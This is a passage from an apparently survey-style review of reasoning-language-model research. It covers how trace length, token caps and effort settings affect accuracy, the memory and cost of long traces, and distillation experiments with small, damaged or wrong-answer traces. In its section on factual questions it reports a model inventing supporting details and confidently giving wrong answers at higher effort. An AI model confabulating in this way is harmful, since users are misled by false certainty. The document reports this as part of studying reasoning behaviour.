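Forcing models to stop reasoning early provides stronger evidence that length matters. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested s1-32B and DeepSeek's 32B distillation of R1 on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, using budget forcing with limits from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

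| Token limit | R1 student | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The large rise up to 8,000 tokens suggests that the models use much of what they write. But it probably overstates how much text the problems require, because a model cut off partway through a long argument does worse than one that planned a short argument.

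Zhou and colleagues emphasize the small decline in accuracy after 12,000 tokens, which they attribute to models abandoning correct answers. The decline may be real, but this experiment is poor evidence for it, partly because the figures are inconsistent. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 79 changes from a right answer to a wrong one and 24 from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers, but the R1 student had only about 33 to lose, and the reported accuracy fell by less than one point. They also found lower accuracy in longer traces when they didn't force the length, but harder problems tend to produce longer traces, so this would happen even if the extra thinking did no harm.

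Hariri and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low, medium and high effort settings on 186 recent competition problems, with 80 attempts per problem at each setting. The model solved 72.6% of the problems at least once at low effort, 91.9% at medium and 93.6% at high (pass@80). So it solved many problems at medium effort that it missed in all 80 low-effort attempts. High effort added little over medium on this measure. About 16% of high-effort attempts reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, while no low-effort attempts did.

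When another model chose one of the 80 attempts without seeing the answer key, accuracy was 58.1% at low effort, 75.8% at medium and 81.7% at high. High effort therefore still helped somewhat when the system had to submit a single answer. However, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to these effort settings, which may change how the model reasons as well as how much it writes.

### How much of the trace a model needs

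A model that benefits from a long trace may still write much more than it needs. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures the excess by cutting a trace into steps and finding the earliest point at which the model can give the correct answer. Everything before that point counts as required reasoning, and everything after it is redundant or harmful. The required amount depends on the model as well as the problem.

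In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the model has the correct answer once it subtracts the overlap twice, and the final test on the numbers up to 15 doesn't change it. But an earlier test on the same range exposed the mistake in its first total. The model can't predict which checks will find an error, so some text that turns out to be redundant was still worth writing. The measurement also uses the answer key, which the model doesn't have when it decides whether to stop.

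Waste is much easier to recognize on trivial problems, where reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for little gain in accuracy, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). It is also easier to recognize when a question leaves out necessary information. The traces often identify the gap early but then continue with guesses about what the user meant.

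Training may cause part of this. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers typically reward a correct answer within a fixed length limit. Under that reward, a model that uses 10,000 tokens to answer 2 + 2 scores the same as one that uses ten, and writing more is safer. The paper proposes teaching the model to judge how hard a task is, so that it shortens its traces on easy tasks without dropping necessary steps on difficult ones.

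Capping the trace can also work. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story know or believe. Several did better with a cap than without one. On the HiToM benchmark, an 8B Qwen model did best with a cap of 1,000 tokens and a 32B one with 2,000, but on ToMATO the 32B model did best with 1,000. Choosing the best cap after seeing the scores makes caps look somewhat better than they would in use, when the best one isn't known beforehand.

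The best cap for mathematics varies even more. Zhou and colleagues put it at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 7,500 for the hardest. Other inconsistencies in their work make the exact numbers doubtful, but a cap that suits the easy problems would clearly cut off work on the hard ones.

### Questions of fact

Longer traces help much less when a question depends on knowing a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without access to search, and increased the amount of thinking with effort settings, token budgets or budget forcing, depending on the model. For most models, accuracy didn't improve consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed.

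Scores sometimes rose when short traces got longer. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their token budget rose from 256 to 1,024, because the smaller budget had often cut them off. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points from low to medium effort on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. High effort more than doubled their token use again without raising their scores further.

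More thinking often produced more wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues had told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. At higher effort, gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to an additional 25% of the SimpleQA questions, 95% of which it had declined to answer at low effort. In one trace, the model invented supporting details as it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was the wrong date. A few models made fewer errors with more thinking, but mostly because they declined more questions. xAI's Grok-3 mini declined to answer 93% of the SimpleQA questions that it stopped getting wrong.

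Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit for facts that nobody can work out from the question, such as a stranger's birthday. Further computation can't give a fixed model any information about such a fact that its weights don't hold. Longer thinking could still help a model retrieve a stored fact, which may explain some of the early gains.

The theorems about written computation show that a small network can make up for limited depth by writing more, but writing can't replace knowledge that the network never stored. Given enough tokens, a small model might derive a theorem it hasn't stored, but it can only guess at a missing date.

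### Memory, time and money

Long traces take a lot of time and memory, mainly because the model writes one token at a time and has to keep information about all the earlier ones. For each token, every layer stores a key, which attention uses to find the token, and a value, which holds what attention reads from it. The stored keys and values are called the key-value cache.

Assume a 32B model with 64 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and 2 bytes for each number. The cache for one token then takes

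2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes = 256 KiB

where the first 2 is for the key and the value. A 200-token prompt needs 50 MiB. After a 10,000-token trace, the cache holds 10,200 tokens and takes about 2.5 GiB, which is 51 times as much.

The weights of this model take another 64 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. That leaves 16 GB on an 80 GB chip, enough for five such traces at once if the software needed no other memory. If the model wrote only 300 tokens after each prompt, the same 16 GB could serve about 120 users.

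The time is harder to reduce. The model can process the whole prompt in a single pass, but the trace takes 10,000 passes, one after another, and each pass has to read all the weights from memory. At 3 terabytes per second, reading 64 GB takes about 21 milliseconds, so the trace would take three and a half minutes. Serving several users together lets them share each read of the weights but doesn't shorten anyone's wait. Providers can shorten the wait by splitting the model across several chips.

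R1-0528 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about as much arithmetic per token as the 32B model. The testing company Artificial Analysis lists its median prices as $1.85 per million input tokens and $2.75 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 200-token prompt costs about 0.04 cents and the trace costs 2.75 cents. Users wait about 82 seconds before the answer begins, compared with a median of 18 seconds for open models of similar size.

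### Better pre-training and shorter traces

The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses, so a 32B model writing 10,000 tokens does about as much computation as a 320B model writing 1,000. The larger model would be the better choice if it needed only a tenth as many tokens.

Models seem to need less text as their pre-training improves. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, also reason better without a written trace.

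Larger models usually have lower perplexity, but so do models trained on more or better data, so the finding is compatible with both the capacity and pre-training explanations. It also doesn't mean that good models can skip the trace on hard problems, since even the 32B model that He and colleagues tested lost more than 50 percentage points on MATH-500 without it.

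## Fine-tuning on a few hundred to a few thousand traces

If long reasoning only needs eliciting, fine-tuning on a small set of example traces should produce most of the gain. In early 2025 several groups tested this on Alibaba's 32B Qwen2.5 models and found large gains.

The procedure is much the same everywhere:

1. Collect problems with known answers, usually from competitions.
2. Have the teacher write a trace and an answer for each.
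3. Throw some of them out, for instance because they are badly formatted, too easy or wrong.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining traces, usually in several passes through the set.
5. Test the student on problems that weren't in the set.

At step 4 the student assigns each token of the teacher's text a probability p, and training lowers the sum of −log p over the trace. The push on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, so a token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1 and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.99. The largest pushes therefore go to tokens the student gave a low probability, such as a "Wait" after a line that looked finished.

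Those tokens seem to matter a lot in long traces. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) replaced −log p with −p, which shrinks the push to p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the unexpected token. The change helped when training on solutions averaging 426 tokens but hurt badly on traces averaging about 9,000 tokens. After training on the long traces, two of the students wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with 13,000 to 14,000 with −log p.

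### s1: 1,000 traces chosen from 59,029 questions

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from the web, and the rest included old AIME papers, science olympiads, law-school admission tests and 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exam in probability. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking generated a trace for each question.

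They then cut the set down by quality, difficulty and diversity. They first removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581, and put 384 of these, from sources they trusted, straight into the final set. Next they removed every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve, which left 24,496. To fill the remaining places, they repeatedly picked a field at random and then a question within it, favoring questions with long traces, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 fields.

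Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. Without budget forcing, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems solved to 15. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.0% to 92.6%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

Only 53.6% of the training answers were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning, and later evidence suggests this did little harm. Yu and colleagues trained several models only on traces that ended in a wrong answer, and these models reached 97.7% of the mathematical accuracy of models trained on correct ones. The difference may be small because a single slip can lead an otherwise sensible trace to a wrong answer.

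To find out whether the selection mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other subsets and on the whole pool:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over fields | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 by all three criteria | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

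Training on a thousand random traces produced most of the gain on MATH-500 but only three of the seven extra correct answers on AIME, and training on a thousand evenly spread traces produced no gain on AIME. This is some evidence against the simplest form of the elicitation view, in which almost any long traces should do. Selecting for length alone wasn't enough either, since the thousand longest traces led to a good score on GPQA (59.6%) but worse results in mathematics than the selected set.

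Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the extra 58,000 traces offer no substantial gain. But AIME has only 30 problems, and their 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the result doesn't rule out a large benefit.

To explain the result, they hypothesize that pre-training had already exposed Qwen2.5 to a great deal of reasoning, and that the fine-tuning "just activates it". None of these runs tests that hypothesis, because they all start from the same pre-trained model.

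### LIMO and the "elicitation threshold"

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, took the same approach with fewer examples and made a stronger claim. They started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a 7B mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only the 817 that R1 and other strong models often failed to solve. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500.

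The LIMO ("less is more") hypothesis sets two conditions for eliciting reasoning with few examples. Pre-training must have encoded the relevant knowledge thoroughly, and the examples must serve as "cognitive templates" that show the model how to use it. Ye and colleagues call the amount of demonstration a model needs its "elicitation threshold", and they hold that it depends on those two conditions and not on how hard the task is. This implies that a model with weaker mathematical pre-training should gain little from the same 817 traces, which fits their comparison of two Qwen generations of the same size.

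LIMO reports a gain of about 41 points and s1 a gain of 23, but part of that difference comes from their baselines. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 30 problems. Ye and colleagues measured 16.5% for LIMO, while Muennighoff and colleagues reported 26.7% for s1. Measured from the higher baseline, LIMO's gain would be 30 points. Differences between gains in separate papers therefore mean little unless one team has tested both models.

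The figures also changed in a second release, which GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's public repository, dates to 30 July 2025. The model trained on that release's new set of 800 examples scores 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 95.6% on MATH-500. The original 817-example model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before that exam took place, so Qwen2.5's pre-training data can't have included those problems.

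Ye and colleagues tested which traces make good training data. They gathered several solutions to each of 500 problems, sorted them into five quality levels and trained a model on each level. In the first version of the paper, the model trained on the best level beat the one trained on the worst by about 15 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH-500. The worst solutions listed bare steps and rarely checked them, while the best explained each step and verified the results. In the second version, they scored traces with a formula based on length and the frequency of certain keywords. "Quality" here therefore roughly means long, explicit and full of checks, and the test shows that models learn more from such traces than from terse ones.

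They also trained the student on R1's solutions to three sets of 500 problems, one easy, one harder and one from old AIME papers. Changing only the problems moved the student's AIME 2024 score by 16 points, to a high of 51.5%. But R1 probably wrote longer solutions to the harder problems, and old AIME problems resemble new ones.

Yu and colleagues got a rather different result. They trained two Qwen3 base models, each only on problems it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for the 8B model and 643 for the 14B model, with many traces per problem. The gains nearly matched those from training on 3,000 random problems. The models could already solve the problems they trained on, so learning new solutions can't explain much of the improvement. The traces averaged only about 1,300 tokens, however, which is short compared with R1's. Perhaps hard problems help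 mainly because the teacher model writes longer traces for them. Testing this would require training on easy problems with equally long traces, which neither team did.

In *LIMO*, training on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from NuminaMath lowered the model's AIME 2024 score to 6.5%, ten points below where it started. Those solutions covered over a hundred times as many problems as the 817 traces, so the number of problems plainly wasn't what mattered.

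A second comparison is less reliable. The same model trained on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of 114,000 examples written by R1, scored 50.2% on AIME 2024, which Ye and colleagues blame on unfocused problem selection. But the model also scored lower on GPQA than it had before this training, and it reached only 80.6% on MATH-500, where Bespoke-32B, which another team trained on 17,000 traces, scored 93.0%. Something probably went wrong in the OpenThoughts training run or its scoring, so the result is poor evidence that more traces do harm.

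### A thousand traces against reinforcement learning

Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as an assistant, probably with some RL, so s1 and LIMO may have built on more than pre-training. Hu, Lu and colleagues started from the base model instead in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025). They had R1 write one trace for each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and kept every trace, including the 15% with wrong answers. They then compared the model fine-tuned on these traces with three public models that other teams had made by applying RL directly to the same base.

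| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME 2024 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% | 1,148 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.4% | 1,182 |
| ORZ-32B | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% | 10,174 |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% | 7,916 |
| R1 student | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 13,975 |

The AIME scores are averaged over 32 attempts per problem, so they are less noisy than s1's scores, which use a single attempt. The lead on AIME 2025 is too large to be sampling noise. On HMMT, another school competition from February 2025, the student scored 34.6% and the best RL model 20.9%.

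Some of the other differences come from formatting. DAPO's developers rewarded only whole-number answers, and in one MATH-500 problem the model works out a fraction and then submits an integer. The base model's score also depends heavily on the wording of its prompt. It scored 16.8% on AIME 2024 with the bare question, but 4.7% and 5.8% with two standard templates. A team that used one of those templates for its baseline could report a gain 11 or 12 points larger without training a better model.

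On AIME 2024, the base model's pass@8 was 46.9%, below the student's score with one attempt. So the traces did more than make the model settle on answers it was already finding within a few tries. With many more than eight attempts, though, the base model might have found answers it reaches only rarely.

Hu and colleagues argue that the student learned to reason more flexibly. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" are common in its traces and R1's but rare in those of the base model and the RL models. To test whether the words themselves mattered, they blocked the student from writing them. Its score fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. In one answer, it switched to Chinese and used equivalent expressions. It had evidently learned when to question a step, as well as the usual English words for doing so.

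It is not entirely clear whether this counts as elicitation. The base model almost never backtracked, but after 295 training steps it did so constantly. Either it could already carry out such checks and only had to learn to start them, or it learned something new quickly. The speed of the change suggests elicitation. The training setup cut traces at 16,384 tokens, so the whole set holds at most 15 million tokens, compared with trillions in pre-training. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn new mathematics from it.

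Hu and colleagues put the student's training at about three hours on 16 GPUs, and direct RL at typically more than 48 hours on more than 64, or over 60 times as many GPU-hours. But the student copied R1, which DeepSeek had itself trained with large-scale RL. The comparison is uneven because it leaves out the roughly $5.9 million spent on computing for R1 and its base model. At the $2.75 per million output tokens listed for R1-0528, a thousand traces of 10,000 tokens cost only $27.50. Hu and colleagues showed that imitating a model trained with large-scale RL works better than doing a small RL run, which is useful if somebody else has already paid to train the larger model.

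Selection also takes work that the size of the final dataset doesn't show. Muennighoff and colleagues generated 59,000 traces to get their thousand, and Ye and colleagues ran strong reasoning models several times on each problem that survived the first filter. Hu and colleagues managed without filtering, which is a good reason to think careful selection isn't essential when the problems are already hard and the teacher is strong.

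The version published in the Findings of the ACL conference in July 2026 is more modest. It is now titled *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), and the abstract describes the work as a controlled case study.

### Do a few thousand traces suffice?

The second version of *LIMO* offers the most direct test on a 32B model. Ye and colleagues ranked about 2,000 problems by the score of their best trace and trained on the top 400, the top 800 and so on. AIME 2024 accuracy was 57.5% with 400 traces, 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. On this one exam, the first 400 traces raised accuracy by 41 points and the next 1,600 raised it by 12. DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, which is 3 points higher than the 2,000-trace model, or one more problem solved.

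Those figures probably exaggerate how fast the returns fall. The best-scoring traces were used first, so later ones would have added less even if the student could still learn a lot more. DeepSeek's set also covered much more than mathematics, and its student started from a different version of the model. The teacher can matter more than the number of traces, as two 32B models trained on 17,000 traces each suggest. Sky-T1, trained on traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview, scored 43.3%, while Bespoke-32B, trained on traces from R1, scored 63.3%.

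Another complication is that a larger set usually means more training. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated the two by fixing the number of training updates at 51,200 and trading distinct traces against repeated passes. These are average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA:

| Distinct traces × passes | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
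|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 × 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 × 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 × 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 × 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Training Olmo 3 on 400 traces 128 times worked more than twice as well as training it on 51,200 traces once, even though Kopiczko and colleagues had tuned the learning rate on the single-pass run. After the 128 passes, the model could predict every token of its training traces. Such memorization is normally a sign of overfitting, and the researchers say they can't explain why it helps here.

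Part of the gain comes from the model learning to finish its answers, which is hardly a new reasoning ability. Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one training pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and unfinished answers count as wrong.

A few hundred traces were enough for Olmo 3 but not for the two Qwen3 models in the table, so the Olmo 3 result may not generalize. Qwen3-8B did best with 3,200 distinct traces and Qwen3-4B with 6,400. With 400, the 4B model scored less than half its best.

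The table also doesn't include 16 passes over 51,200 traces, because that would take far more computation. In a smaller experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of passes at 16 and increased the number of traces from 400 to 1,600. The extra traces helped much more when the teacher was better. Olmo 3's average rose from 26.1% to 35.5% with traces from Qwen3-8B, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with traces from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

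Similarly, when Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on only 512 correct traces, it averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests. Adding 2,560 traces with wrong answers raised the average to 26.4%. The benefit of adding these traces shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

They also report that training on solutions to 500 problems worked as well as training on solutions to 16,000. The teacher made 128 attempts at each of the 500 problems and 4 at each of the 16,000, about 64,000 attempts in both cases, and the team kept the correct ones. Variety of problems mattered little at that scale, but the student still trained on tens of thousands of solutions, so the result doesn't show that 500 traces are enough.

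The claim that a few thousand traces suffice is roughly right for a 32B model with strong mathematical pre-training, fine-tuned on traces from a good teacher and tested on AIME. Most of the gain comes from the first thousand traces. Student models such as Qwen3-4B need more varied traces, and no experiment here shows that adding traces eventually stops helping.

### What transfers outside mathematics

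Training on mathematics alone improves scores in other subjects. The student that Hu and colleagues trained on AIME problems rose from 52.3% to 75.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test that includes law, economics and psychology. The original LIMO model rose from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA. It also improved on Chinese-language mathematics, from 27.3% to 75.4% on the CHMath set.

Measuring from a base model makes these gains look larger than they are. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, yet Yu and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 16.2%. A score below chance usually means the model isn't giving a usable answer. Fine-tuning raised the score to 29.6%, and much of that gain may come from the model learning to pick an option and state it properly. ORZ-32B, which was trained by RL without any R1 traces, scored 70.9% on MMLU-Pro, so most of the gain Hu and colleagues found on that benchmark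 doesn't depend on copying a teacher.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better test, because Meta had already trained it to answer questions. After fine-tuning on correct mathematical traces, it improved from 34.9% to 42.3% on MMLU-Pro, from 24.5% to 32.7% on GPQA and from 17.7% to 21.5% on a set of programming problems. These gains are smaller but more believable. Mathematical traces contain no law or biology, so the model must have been making better use of knowledge it already had, as the elicitation view predicts.

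## Fine-tuning on damaged, shortened or missing traces

Fine-tuning on a few thousand traces can improve a student model a lot, but the gain could come from the facts, methods, arithmetic or final answers in the traces, or from their examples of checking and changing course. To test one of these, researchers damage it in the traces, fine-tune one copy of the model on the intact traces and another on the damaged ones, then compare both with the original model. If the damaged traces work almost as well, the student didn't need whatever the damage removed. If the gain disappears, either the student needed it or the damage spoiled something else too.

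If the elicitation view is right, false facts in the training traces should do little harm, because the student model has already learned the true ones and only needs training to use them.

### A small training set and a small update

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known tests of fine-tuning on damaged traces in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 intact R1 traces for mathematics and programming problems. Its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 84.8% to 90.8% on MATH-500, and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6%, 85.5% and 59.1% on the same tests. Bespoke-32B, trained on the same public set of traces, solved two more AIME problems, which illustrates how much AIME scores vary.

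The training was repeated with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 26 million numbers. LoRA with rank 64 adds the product of a 5,120 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 5,120 matrix, which together hold about 655,000 numbers, or 2.5% as many.

LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. With 17,000 traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, both methods reached 33.3% on AIME 2024, and LoRA was 1.2 points behind on MATH-500. With only 7,000 traces, LoRA solved two more AIME problems than full fine-tuning. Earlier studies found LoRA much weaker at teaching new knowledge, so Li and colleagues infer that long reasoning depends more on learning a pattern than on learning facts.

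The inference is reasonable, but a low-rank update can still be large. Li and colleagues say they updated fewer than 5% of the parameters, and 5% of 32 billion is 1.6 billion. An update of about that size could hold a lot of new material, so using a much lower rank would be a stronger test of the claim.

### Random digits and shuffled steps

For the damage tests, Li and colleagues used 4,618 mathematical traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, all ending in correct answers. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each of these variants:

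- An equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers took the place of the correct ones.
- Random digits replaced some or all of the digits, so that a trace might claim that 1 + 1 = 3.
- GPT-4o-mini found the sentences with words such as "wait" and "but", and the researchers removed some or all of them.
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct split each trace into steps wherever it backtracked, checked itself or changed direction. The researchers then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces.

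The last kind of damage did not change the written solution that follows the trace. The average in the results below also includes AMC 2023, an easier school competition.

| Training traces | Average | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% | 16.7% | 84.8% | 47.6% |
| Intact | 66.3% | 40.0% | 89.2% | 58.5% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% | 30.0% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
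| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 30.0% | 85.6% | 54.8% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| All keywords removed | 63.0% | 33.3% | 86.6% | 54.4% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | 13.3% | 79.2% | 45.4% |
| All steps replaced | 44.5% | 10.0% | 77.0% | 41.1% |

The paper reports an average of 56.7% for the original model, but the model's four scores average 54.2%. With the corrected baseline, fine-tuning on the shuffled traces yields a gain of two points instead of a slight loss.

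Li and colleagues summarize their results in the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The results support the first half of that claim well. Shuffling, deleting or replacing every step left the student 15 to 39 problems below the original model on MATH-500, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The damage also shows in the students' responses. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on replaced steps, a student might announce a "Case 2" without a Case 1. A student trained on traces with 67% of their steps deleted used 45 times as many keywords as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but was no more accurate on average, which shows that length and the right vocabulary aren't enough.

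The second half of the claim, that content has minimal effect, is weaker. Training on traces with wrong answers, 70% of digits randomized or keywords removed lost between a quarter and just over a third of the gain from intact traces, which isn't obviously minimal. These losses may also be mostly noise. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point drop from wrong answers. The average score was 62.3% with 20% of the keyword sentences removed, 65.9% with half removed and 63.0% with all removed, so scores can move by three points for no visible reason. Li and colleagues also stress that randomizing half the digits lowered the AIME score by only 3.3 points, while shuffling 67% of the steps lowered it by 13.3, but those drops amount to one problem and four problems.

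The most damaging change was to content. When every digit was random, the student could solve almost nothing, though it could still learn when 70% were random. Arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose the surrounding text determines the correct digit, which is replaced with a random one 70% of the time. A tenth of the replacements happen to be right, so the correct digit still appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time, and each wrong digit only 7%. A student that learns these frequencies and picks the most likely digit is right every time. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, and the student learns that numbers in a calculation needn't follow from anything. The 70% test therefore shows that a student can learn despite random errors, not that the numbers are unimportant.

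Structure and content are also hard to separate, so "each step should follow from the earlier ones" describes the finding better than "structure, not content" does. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, "Wait, 15 is a multiple of both" makes sense only after the count on the small range has exposed a mistake. Shuffling puts the correction before the mistake, which breaks the order and also makes the sentence false or meaningless there. Because the final solution stayed intact, the student also practiced writing a correct solution after a trace that didn't lead to it.

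### Traces that end in wrong answers

Yu and colleagues tested wrong answers on a larger scale and with less noise. They took 3,000 competition problems and had Qwen3-4B make 16 attempts at each. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 ended in a correct answer and 25,778 in a wrong one. They fine-tuned separate students on the two sets and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests, with 16 attempts at every problem. These are the results with the standard loss:

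| Student | Original | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Wrong traces kept 94.7% of the gain that correct ones produced when results from a second loss function are included. Llama was the most sensitive, losing about a fifth of its gain in the table. This fits the results of s1, which tolerated wrong answers in almost half its training set.

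Yu and colleagues tested students on their own training problems to check whether they had memorized the answers. Memorizing wrong answers should have made the students worse at those problems, but Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on wrong traces, and to 36.4% after training on correct ones. So the student learned to solve many problems for which it had seen only wrong solutions.

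Many of these wrong traces are mostly correct, though. In one example, the problem is to multiply 8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The correct trace notices that almost everything cancels and gets 502. The wrong trace cancels the same way but starts its index at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to local errors like this one, not to incoherent reasoning.

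The choice of teacher is another limitation. No teacher in this study was as large as R1, and the main test used Qwen3-4B, a small model, with its thinking mode off, so the traces were short and had far less backtracking than R1's. The researchers later repeated the comparison with thinking mode on, which produces much longer traces. Qwen3-4B-Base then reached 46.5% with correct traces and 44.4% with wrong ones, so training on wrong traces gave 92% of the gain from correct ones. With Google's Gemma3-12B-it as the teacher, correct and wrong traces gave nearly equal results.

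Their results with only 500 problems, and with problems the students could already solve, support the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues propose what they call the behavioral hypothesis, that training on long traces helps mainly by teaching a model how to organize a long piece of reasoning, and less by teaching it new facts.

If that is right, a trace's mistakes may even be useful, as long as the trace later corrects them. In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) used a language model to divide traces into separate approaches to the problem, then removed some of them. Removing every repeated approach mostly helped. A Qwen2.5-14B student trained on R1's traces improved from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2024, and its outputs were a third shorter. When Luo and colleagues also removed the failed approaches, the same student's AIME score fell to 40.0% and its MATH-500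 score fell from 91.4% to 88.2%. Two other students also did worse, while Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly on MATH-500.

These numbers are noisy too. Removing only one or two repeated approaches per trace lowered the R1-trained student's AIME score to 38.3%, which makes little sense if removing all of them helps. Still, deleting failed approaches hurt three of the four students on MATH-500, plausibly because traces without dead ends contain no examples of noticing one and leaving it. Deleting failed approaches also breaks later sentences that refer back to them, so it partly repeats the deletion test by Li and colleagues.

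### Shortened and summarized traces

If student models mainly learn a way of working, a summary of the trace might be enough, because it would keep the method and leave out the clutter.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on ordinary short solutions from NuminaMath, a mixed collection, instead of the 4,618 long traces, and its MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Part of that loss comes from who wrote the solutions. When they deleted every step of the traces and kept only the final solutions, written by the related model QwQ, the trained model scored 79.2%. Both scores were well below the 89.2% from full traces.

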